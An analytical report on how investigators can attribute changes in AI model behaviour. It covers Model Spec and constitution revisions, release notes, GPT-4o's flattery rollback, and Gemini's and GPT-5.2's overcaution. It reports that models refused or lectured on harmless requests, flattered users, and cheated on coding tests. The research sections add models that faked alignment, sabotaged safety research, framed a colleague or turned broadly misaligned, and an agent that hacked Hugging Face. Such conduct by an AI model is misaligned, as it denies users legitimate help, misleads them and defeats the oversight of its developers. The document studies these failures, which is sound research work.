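A developer can make an unintended change look intended by rewriting its specification to match. Suppose a model unexpectedly starts refusing to compare election candidates, and the company adds a rule against such comparisons two months later. Anyone who reads only the current specification will take the refusals for policy. The older version shows that the refusals began before the rule was published, although the company may already have had an internal policy against such comparisons.

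Testing an old snapshot against the new rule also helps. If it already follows the rule, the text may describe existing behavior. If only later snapshots follow it, the developer probably trained them to. OpenAI's release notes don't identify any revision as one made to match unintended behavior, so outsiders have to look for such cases themselves.

Developers also revise specifications for reasons unrelated to a model's behaviour. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared the Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people and adopted some changes where the two differed. Other edits remove advice that models no longer need. An earlier version told models to show their work on hard calculations, but OpenAI says its newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, so the behaviour would probably continue if that line were removed.

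Revising a specification can also make an unchanged model appear to have changed. A snapshot that met every rule in January may break several in October because those rules are new. When OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models followed the Spec much better than its best system of the previous May, it acknowledged that policy updates might account for some of the difference. A comparison over time should apply one version of the rules to every snapshot.

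### The Model Spec from February 2025 to October 2026

The table lists revisions that OpenAI announced in this period, with a change in behaviour that each could help to explain.

| Date | Main revisions | Possible change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| February 12, 2025 | Greater emphasis on intellectual freedom; guidance against flattery | More discussion of contested topics |
| September 12, 2025 | A new top authority level, called root; principles for agents; a new style of refusal | More partial help in place of flat refusals |
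| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; a section on users' ties to other people | Less encouragement of emotional reliance on the model |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | More caution with teenagers |
| August 18, 2026 | Guidance on false premises and on the model's own limits | More correction of mistaken questions |
| October 29, 2026 | Five values; new guidance on context and oversight; removal of most style guidance | More use of remembered details, with more discretion about them |

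The October 2026 revision is the hardest to interpret because it changed the whole document's structure. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The revision's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI says these principles were already in the document. A heading such as "care" is therefore not evidence that OpenAI began to want caring models with this revision.

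Comparing the openings of the two versions could also mislead. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27, 2025 began with three goals: to deploy models that empower people, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company's licence to operate. Those were goals for OpenAI, which had explained that they were not direct instructions to the model, whereas the five values describe how the model should act.

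OpenAI also adjusted some defaults, so the revision did more than rearrange old rules. But Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. The Spec also covers all users, so it can't explain why GPT-6 became less flattering that day for only some of them. The release note is better evidence about that change because it gives the aim and the users affected.

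*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compares how the old and new versions of the spec classify the ways a model could cause harm. The old version listed misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one lists failures originating with GPT, harmful instructions from users or developers, and manipulation by third parties. It splits harmful instructions by source but puts misaligned goals and execution errors in one category.

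Mowshowitz would keep goals and mistakes separate, which matters for attribution. If an agent deletes a user's files, an investigator wants to know whether it was pursuing something the user didn't want or picked the wrong folder. These were different kinds of failure under the old wording, but the new wording classes both as failures originating with GPT. The edit is not evidence that models have become more or less likely to do either.

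**Side effects of a model's actions.** In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that agents should minimise irreversible actions, disclose them and prefer reversible approaches. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision moved this principle from root level, which users can't override, to user level, which they can explicitly override. The text now more clearly supports an agent making irreversible changes that a user has expressly allowed, but making them without permission still breaks the rule.

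The move looks like a relaxation, but it may make little practical difference. Mowshowitz cites the opinion of Anthropic's Claude Opus that users could already do as much under the old version. The new text also gives root-level authority to an instruction that GPT should treat side effects as real even if a task appears to be a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Channel NewsAsia notes that the revision followed OpenAI's disclosure that an agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. If the earlier text had no such instruction, this would be a case of OpenAI revising its rules to forbid bad behaviour that had already occurred.

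OpenAI removed style guidance, arguing that style should depend on each user's preferences. Mowshowitz objects that the deleted material included sections called "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which he doesn't regard as matters of style. If a later model seems colder, the old sections would have been evidence that OpenAI didn't intend the change. Removing them takes away that evidence, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted a colder model.

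### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023. It was a list of short principles, some drawing on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a model used them during training to criticise and compare answers. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a much longer document that explains the character and priorities the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic wrote this version mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people.

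Because Anthropic uses its constitution in training, the text is evidence of what the company wants and may also help cause changes in the model's behavior. If Claude became more protective of users' independence after a revision that stressed independence, the new wording might have directly caused the shift. To test that, Anthropic would have to train one model with the old text and another with the new one.

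The test of wording is harder to apply to a document about character. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. The test gives a fairly clear result for a rule that GPT must not slant its answers to suit a declared Democrat, but an ideal of honest and caring character could fit both a Claude that softens bad news and one that delivers it bluntly.

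Both versions address moralising. The 2023 principles favour answers that are not preachy or condescending, and the 2026 text treats unrequested moral lectures as a form of excessive caution. If a new Claude model lectured people who had asked for a recipe, both documents would be evidence that the change was unintended. They would be much less useful for explaining a small shift in how Claude weighs privacy against safety, because the two texts differ so much in form that few other passages have a direct counterpart.

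An investigator who studies another developer should first check whether that developer had a public specification on the date of the change. If it didn't, system prompts can partly fill the gap, as xAI's did for Grok. System prompts show what a company told one product to do, but not what the company was aiming for in training.

### What release notes leave out

OpenAI's note of August 12, 2024 began with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements". OpenAI could not yet say exactly how the new GPT-4o's answers differed, because measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. If the update had made the model slightly more deferential, OpenAI might have left this out of the note because nobody had measured it. Another note, from November 5, 2024, announced an update to GPT-4o mini without describing it.

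The April 25, 2025 note for the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is more detailed. It lists better decisions about which memories to save, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds. It doesn't mention that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company disclosed the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

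Leaving out the reward signal was normal practice, though the omission looks suspicious in hindsight. None of OpenAI's notes on GPT-4o from August 2024 up to that date mentions one. The notes describe what users might notice and rarely explain how training produced it. OpenAI did tell users in the April note that the model's manner had changed.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little silence proves. An investigator starts with three explanations for a change: a 60 per cent chance that it was designed and the company had no wish to hide it, a 35 per cent chance that it was an accident, and a 5 per cent chance that it was designed and the company wanted to hide it. Release notes leave out half of the ordinary designed changes, 90 per cent of the accidents and all of the hidden designs. The overall chance of silence is:

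0.60 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.665

Dividing each part by the total gives the new probabilities. The probability of an ordinary design falls from 60 to 45 per cent, while that of an accident rises from 35 to 47 per cent and that of a hidden design from 5 to 8 per cent. The company's silence makes an accident somewhat more likely, but an ordinary design is still almost as likely, and a hidden design remains the least likely explanation. Silence would be stronger evidence against an ordinary design if the company almost always announced changes of that kind.

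Evidence that a developer concealed a change would have to come from outside the published release notes, such as a draft note that described the new behaviour and an instruction to delete the description. A test plan that predicted no change could be evidence of an accident. A change can also go unmentioned for innocent reasons, as when OpenAI unintentionally cut GPT-5.2's thinking time and disclosed the cut only when it corrected the mistake 25 days later.

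What a release note mentions is usually better evidence of intent than what it omits, especially if it names a specific aim before anyone complains. But the company writes the note after seeing the finished model, so it can present an unexpected change as an intended one.

The date on a note also needs checking. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party collection, first recorded OpenAI's note on the October 29 Spec revision on November 6. It recorded the GPT-6 note, which has the same date, on October 29. Releasebot may have missed the first note for a week, or OpenAI may have added it to its page late. A copy of that page archived on October 30 could show which happened.

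## Recognising side effects of training done for another purpose

Developers do not set side effects as targets in a specification and usually do not mention them in release notes, so an investigator has to infer them from what the developer was training for and where the new behaviour appeared. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is unusually well documented on both points.

### GPT-4o's flattery

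OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. It monitored usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An answer saved that Monday could therefore come from the new weights with the edited prompt or from the old weights, and an investigator shouldn't put the two in one sample.

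In its first statement, OpenAI said it had wanted to make GPT-4o's default personality more intuitive and effective, and had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it said that the update's changes had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The update also added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means pleasing the user at the expense of honesty. Besides praising users, the updated model validated their doubts and reinforced their negative emotions.

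Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings this way, since it had collected them for years. But OpenAI said in its first statement that it also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to help teach models its principles, so the new element may have been the separate reward rather than the data.

The earlier example about leaving a job showed that a change in reward weights can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Whether it does depends on the question, as in this second example, which also uses invented numbers. In one case, the model can give a user candid or flattering advice about a business plan. In the other, it can correct her arithmetic or agree with her wrong total. The last three columns give the combined score when the thumbs signal has a weight of 0, 30 or 40 per cent and the primary signal has the rest.

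| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | 0% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid advice | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | **0.65** | 0.60 |
| Flattering advice | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.63 | **0.64** |
| Correct total | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.90 | **0.75** | **0.70** |
| Agreement with the wrong total | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Training favours the pleasing answer once the weight of the thumbs signal exceeds a / (a + b), where a is that answer's disadvantage on the primary signal and b is its advantage on the thumbs signal. This threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33 per cent, for the business plan and 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 70 per cent, for the arithmetic. At a weight of 40 per cent, training would therefore push the model towards flattering advice but still favour correct sums, so a developer that mainly tested mathematics would miss the problem.

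*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a training setup that uses medical conversations and gives a small model, Qwen3-4B, part of its reward for being sycophantic. The model reliably learns to exploit that part of the reward, which makes the setup useful for testing remedies.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before release, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

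Another weakness of the A/B tests was that they measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same thing the new signal rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on them.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results from users and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release.

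By this account, the flattery only narrowly counts as an unforeseen side effect. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but those discussions were too general to count as foresight. The flattery would count as foreseen if a tester's note specifically mentioning it from before April 24 came to light.

The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which part of it was responsible. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. The explanation is plausible and fits how reinforcement learning works, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

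### The o4-mini snapshot

OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini snapshot on June 6, 2025, after training meant to improve the length of answers had led to more content flags. This case is harder to interpret because the company didn't report whether the answers had become longer or shorter, or what kind of content had set off the flags.

If the answers became longer, the flags could have increased without any change in the model's values. If each paragraph has a 0.2 per cent chance of triggering a flag, a three-paragraph answer has about a 0.6 per cent chance and a five-paragraph answer about a 1.0 per cent chance. Flags per answer rise by two-thirds while flags per paragraph stay the same. Anyone with the data could check this by comparing equal amounts of text from the two snapshots. The increase in flags is clearly an unwanted effect of training for length, but on the public evidence the model's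 values may not have changed.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour on almost any topic. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, using prompts that did not ask for flawed code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

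The control experiments are the most useful part for attributing the effect to a cause. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect, which also depended on whether the request gave a harmless reason for the insecure code.

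Domingues and colleagues have since run one of the most carefully controlled comparisons. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 questions and tasks. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the content of the answers caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning itself. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data, so a request for malware, for example, did not count for a model trained on insecure code. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

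Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could behave quite differently. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on insecure code led to control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations. An investigator who uses a single score could miss an update that makes a model more deceptive but less abusive.

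The size of the effect also depends on details that have little to do with harm. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed only the format of the prompts and found that this could strongly alter the result. *Position* (2026) used harmless training data. After training on unusual aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological preferences, 47 of 1,039 did (4.5 per cent). Another group had reported 4.0 per cent for deliberately misaligned code. *Position* concludes that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment. But grading errors could account for a good part of rates this low, so they must be compared with the original model's rate on the same questions.

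In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe how a difference in answer length nearly misled them. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, so the model seemed to have become immune. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model.

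Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but questioned how robust it is. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that retraining on good answers usually reduced misalignment to near zero, whichever task had caused it. If that also holds for commercial models, unrelated training could remove a side effect by the next snapshot, so its disappearance would not show that the developer had found the cause.

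### Cheating on coding tasks

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that it is closely related to specification gaming. For example, a model that has to write a program might make the program exit before the tests run, so that no test fails.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which they gave a model information about possible cheats, either in its prompt or in invented documents added to its training. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where those cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, and in situations unrelated to the tasks it also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. This result is closer to a real side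 effect than that of the insecure code experiment, because a developer might use these tasks to improve a model's programming.

Outsiders can't rerun the study, because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights or the tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt it with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In the version with prompts, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, even though the prompt asked them not to. Misalignment was much less consistent, and the runs with the worst behaviour averaged only 4.0 to 6.4 per cent across six tests.

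In the version with documents, one run of a small model, Olmo 7B, reached an average misalignment rate of 12.8 per cent. About 10.8 points of that came from a single test, in which the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague to expand its own role. It did so in 65 per cent of attempts. A control model trained with the cheats blocked also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so it is less clear how much of the rise came from cheating. For two of the four models, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen.

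Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model usually had to cheat to pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, with no such rise in runs where it never learned to.

They then repeated the training with an extra line in the prompt, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still cheated, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. As with the insecure code, giving a harmless reason for the behaviour kept it from leading to broader misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the tasks.

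Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same message in advance, with about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as acceptable. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated opinion after one stage of training therefore poorly predicted how the next stage would change it, so a developer that checks opinions between stages could miss a side effect that appears only later.

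### Warmth and accuracy

The experiments on insecure code and cheating used training data that most people would recognise as bad. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, instead studied warmth, a goal that companies openly pursue. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations to be warmer, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses and compared each with its original version.

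The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the 7.4-point average is the better figure for the general effect.

The gap in error rates grew in situations that most encourage a warm answer. When users said they were sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 12.1 points when they also expressed an emotion.

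Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **General damage from fine-tuning.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Weaker safeguards.** The warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Shorter answers.** The warm models wrote less, and shorter answers contained more errors. After adjustment for length, the rise in errors was still 7.0 points.
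- **Any change of style.** The researchers trained three models on cold rewrites of the same responses. The change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

The cold models are the strongest evidence that warmth itself was responsible, although warm and cold rewrites may also differ in other ways. The researchers compared only 50 of the warm rewrites with the originals, so factual errors could have entered the training data unnoticed.

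The results fit what happened with GPT-4o. Training for a pleasant manner produced more agreement with users, which barely showed up on standard tests. But Ibrahim and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, with no reward for user approval, so their study shows that warmth alone can have this effect, not that it caused OpenAI's problem. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had similar but weaker and less consistent effects, so an investigator who finds a warmer and less accurate assistant still has to rule out an edited prompt.

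### Traits that spread through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves an animal such as a cat, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
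2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without telling it about the animal.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's animal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that the patterns are invisible to people, so inspecting the data doesn't help. In the standard setup, the teacher and the student start as identical models. The effect is most relevant to a developer that trains a new version on the output of an earlier version from the same family.

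Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with add-ons of moderate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent with the prompt used in training, 19.9 per cent with a ChatGPT prompt and 12.9 per cent with no prompt. An investigator who tested each set of weights with each prompt would see an interaction between the two and might wrongly blame the prompt.

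Whether subliminal learning matters for commercial models depends partly on whether it is only a product of LoRA, which is unsettled. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's API. Nief and colleagues say OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, but Ibrahim and colleagues say it trains all the weights. If Ibrahim and colleagues are right, subliminal learning can't be only a product of LoRA.

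Other results from 2026 are also mixed. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) replaced the numbers with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student, two weakly and one not at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that, among 30 traits, related ones tended to pass on together. A developer could therefore see a student change in a trait that its teacher had not obviously shown.

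Training on another model's output can also pass on bad habits that are visible in that output. In *Countdown-Code*, a model learned to cheat when only 1 per cent of the training examples generated by another model contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task. In such a case, the last stage of training would look like the cause, although the model had learned to cheat earlier.

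### Why the effects spread

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may operate in the same update.

A model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to general traits. *Follow the Gradient* describes work in which models trained on different bad data developed a similar pattern for general misalignment. The researchers argue that training produces this broad solution because it is more stable and fits the data better than a narrow one. If they are right, behaving badly in general is easier to learn than behaving badly only when writing code. But Rao and colleagues found that some internal changes previously linked to emergent misalignment did not consistently accompany it.

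**Inference to a general persona.** Training may teach the model what kind of character would give the answers in its training data. An assistant that slips security flaws into a beginner's program is probably malicious, while one that writes the same code for a class on security is not. This explains why giving a harmless reason for the code in the prompt can prevent the effect. It could also explain the warmth results, since people who want to seem warm often soften unwelcome truths. The persona and the shared representation may be two descriptions of the same thing.

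*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning weakens the effect of the training that had made the model safe. This may not be the whole explanation, because weakened safety training should also make models more likely to fulfil harmful requests. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of this in their misaligned models, and the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm refused such requests as often as before.

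A reward signal measures something easy to count, such as thumbs-up ratings, as a proxy for what the developer wants. If the two diverge, training moves the model towards what the signal measures. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for GPT-4o's flattery.

A new model can inherit traits from the model that wrote its training data. Subliminal learning is one example. In another, Liu and colleagues passed on a political slant through ordinary task answers.

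Domingues and colleagues note that the rival explanations of emergent misalignment come from studies that used different models, data and training methods, so no existing study can show which explanation is right. An investigator can say that an update looks like the result of one of the proposed mechanisms, but needs access to the training process to identify the one responsible.

### How far the experiments apply to products

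Laboratory fine-tuning is often more extreme than product training. Researchers may train a model on nothing but bad advice, while a company mixes many kinds of data and adds safety training. Golechha and colleagues didn't mix other data with their documents about cheating unless they stated otherwise, and Jose and Stastny told their model which cheats would work. Researchers are also more likely to publish an experiment that finds a striking side effect than one that finds nothing, so the literature probably overstates how common these effects are.

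Some experiments may understate the risk, however. The contamination in *Countdown-Code* was slight, and Ibrahim and colleagues trained on varied conversations, not the intimate ones that a companion app might use. But they also point out that few real messages may combine an emotion, a personal disclosure and a factual question, in which case their tests would exaggerate the effect. The experiments show which side effects are possible and which controls can detect them, but not how likely it is that a particular commercial update had side effects.

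### Signs of a side effect

Each of these signs makes a side effect more likely, but each can also have another explanation.

| Sign | Another explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour appears on topics far from the training aim | The developer had a broader aim than it announced, or earlier text in the conversation prompted the behaviour | Read internal targets; ask the same questions in a new conversation |
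| The behaviour breaks a rule older than the update | The developer changed its policy before it changed the public text | Look for a dated internal policy |
| The behaviour earns more of something that training rewarded | Users like the behaviour, and the developer chose it for that reason | Check whether the developer measured the behaviour itself before release |
| Tests of the intended skill look good, but users complain about something else | Users have started to ask different questions, or one complaint has encouraged others | Repeat saved questions on both versions |
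| The shift comes with a change in length or format | More text gives a grader or filter more to flag | Compare equal amounts of text |
| The new model shares an odd habit with the model that wrote its training data | Both learned it from the same older data, or the developer wanted it in both | Retrain with another model's output |
| The developer quickly withdraws the update | The developer wanted the change but not the public reaction | Read plans written before release |

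Spread to unrelated topics is probably the most informative sign of a side effect, because a developer that wants better code has no obvious reason to want different relationship advice. Earlier text in the conversation could also explain the change, so it still needs checking. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses models that became broadly misaligned after reading harmful examples in their prompt, with no change to their weights. A chatbot that retrieves documents or remembers old conversations could pick up such examples without any update.

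Several signs of a side effect can also depend on the same source. In GPT-4o's case, users saw the flattery for themselves, and the rule against it was public. But outsiders know about the thumbs signal, the good test results and the testers' unease only because OpenAI reported them. If OpenAI's account left something out, all of that evidence could mislead in the same direction.

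## Recognising deliberate changes that go too far

A developer might train a model to be more careful with dangerous requests and find that the new version won't explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife. This developer wanted more caution, whereas OpenAI did not intend to make GPT-4o flatter people. The training produced either too much caution or caution where the developer wanted none, and these two kinds of overshoot need different repairs.

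Suppose a model rates the risk of each request from 0 to 1 and refuses anything above a cut-off. If the developer sets the cut-off at 0.5 when 0.6 would have been right, the model refuses mildly risky requests on every topic, and raising the cut-off fixes this. But if the model has learned to rate any mention of killing at 0.9, a request for help killing weeds gets the same rating as a request for help killing a neighbour. No cut-off separates those two requests, so the developer has to train the model to rate them differently.

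Real models have no such dial, but their refusals can still show which problem is more likely. Refusing borderline requests on many topics suggests that a model is too cautious, while refusing plainly harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones suggests that its caution is misplaced.

### Gemini's images of people

Google's Gemini chatbot showed both problems in February 2024, within three weeks of gaining the ability to make images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke", and that the company paused the feature.

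On February 23, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so images of German soldiers of the 1940s also showed a range of people.

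Raghavan also wrote that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and had treated harmless prompts as sensitive. Google did want some caution and had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. By this account, the refusals took the caution Google wanted too far.

The account is plausible, but it comes from the company and was given after the complaints. It includes no test results and doesn't explain why the caution grew. "Tuning" could mean training or hidden instructions added to users' prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the behaviour came from the weights. A set of historical prompts that Google used for testing before the launch would be better evidence that it meant to limit the variety.

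Anyone with access to the feature could have checked part of the account with three sets of prompts. The first would ask for people in general, the second would state their ethnicity, and the third would place them in a historical setting. Variety in only the first set would match Google's stated aim, while variety in all three would show that the feature was applying it too broadly. Refusals in the second set would show misplaced caution.

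### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers often teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model learns to react to cues in those requests, including harmless cues. For instance, if many of the harmful examples begin "How do I make", the model may refuse requests for recipes more often. The paper proposes accounting for these cues when choosing the training data.

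The wording of the refusals matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the sentence that declines a request from the explanation that follows, and finds that the declining sentence contributes significantly to refusals of harmless requests. Even stock openings that don't refuse anything can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues. A developer could therefore change which harmless requests the model turns down just by rewriting its example refusals, without changing its policy.

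*Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 between models' safety scores and their rates of refusing harmless requests, across 32 leading systems. This is a rank correlation, so a value of 1 would mean that ranking the models by safety and by refusal of harmless requests gave the same order. The figure is what one would expect if developers often overshoot when making models safer, but it compares different models, so it doesn't prove that extra safety training made any one of them refuse too much.

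An investigator should measure both harmful compliance and needless refusal, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) does in its audit. Suppose an update raises the refusal rate from 85 to 95 per cent for harmful requests, and from 5 to 15 per cent for harmless requests that sound risky. The developer probably intended the first increase and caused the second by going too far. If refusals had risen only for the harmless requests, a new filter or a side effect would be a more likely cause.

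### Cold, then preachy

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less than GPT-4o. When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, many users complained that it felt cold, and later that month OpenAI said it was making the model warmer. OpenAI made more adjustments to tone in 2026. The table separates what OpenAI said it had changed from the complaints it acknowledged when announcing the change.

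| Date in 2026 | Stated change | Complaint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational | None |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured and grounded | None |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer needless refusals and moralising openings | Users found GPT-5.2 Instant overcautious and preachy |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teaser phrases | None |
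| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes more natural, with fewer overlong answers | None |

The best evidence of an overshoot is OpenAI's March 3 announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). The company says it had heard that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. It also concedes that the model's tone could feel "cringe" and that it made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI releases ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and says it's less "cringe"*, a reporter writing as a user compares GPT-5.2 Instant to an overbearing mother and complains of long disclaimers before the answer. The company and the reporter agree about the problem, but neither says how often it occurred, and one reporter's irritation can't show how many users shared it.

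OpenAI illustrates the change with a question about long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant declined to help with hitting a real target, because that could make a weapon more effective, but offered formulas and fictional examples. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow and the wind and started calculating. The older model gave partial help, so an investigator who counted only flat refusals would have missed its excess caution.

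In another example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant opened with "you're not broken", and OpenAI presents the removal of that line as an improvement. But the new model still reassures the user later in its answer that the trouble is not a personal failure. Counting reassuring openings would therefore exaggerate how much the model had changed. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show what it was aiming for, not how often it succeeded.

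The reassurance may have come from GPT-5 Instant's distress training of October 2025, which aimed for supportive, grounding language. "Take a breath", one of the phrases OpenAI later cut back, suits someone in a panic but not someone with a question about dating. If that training was the source, the behaviour was intended but appeared in the wrong context. OpenAI didn't make this connection in its announcement, and GPT-5.2 was a later model with its own training. A first test would be to put the dating question to snapshots from before and after October 3.

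The other rows of the table are weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 Instant's second change came 19 days after its first, which could mean that the first went too far or that the company had planned two separate improvements.

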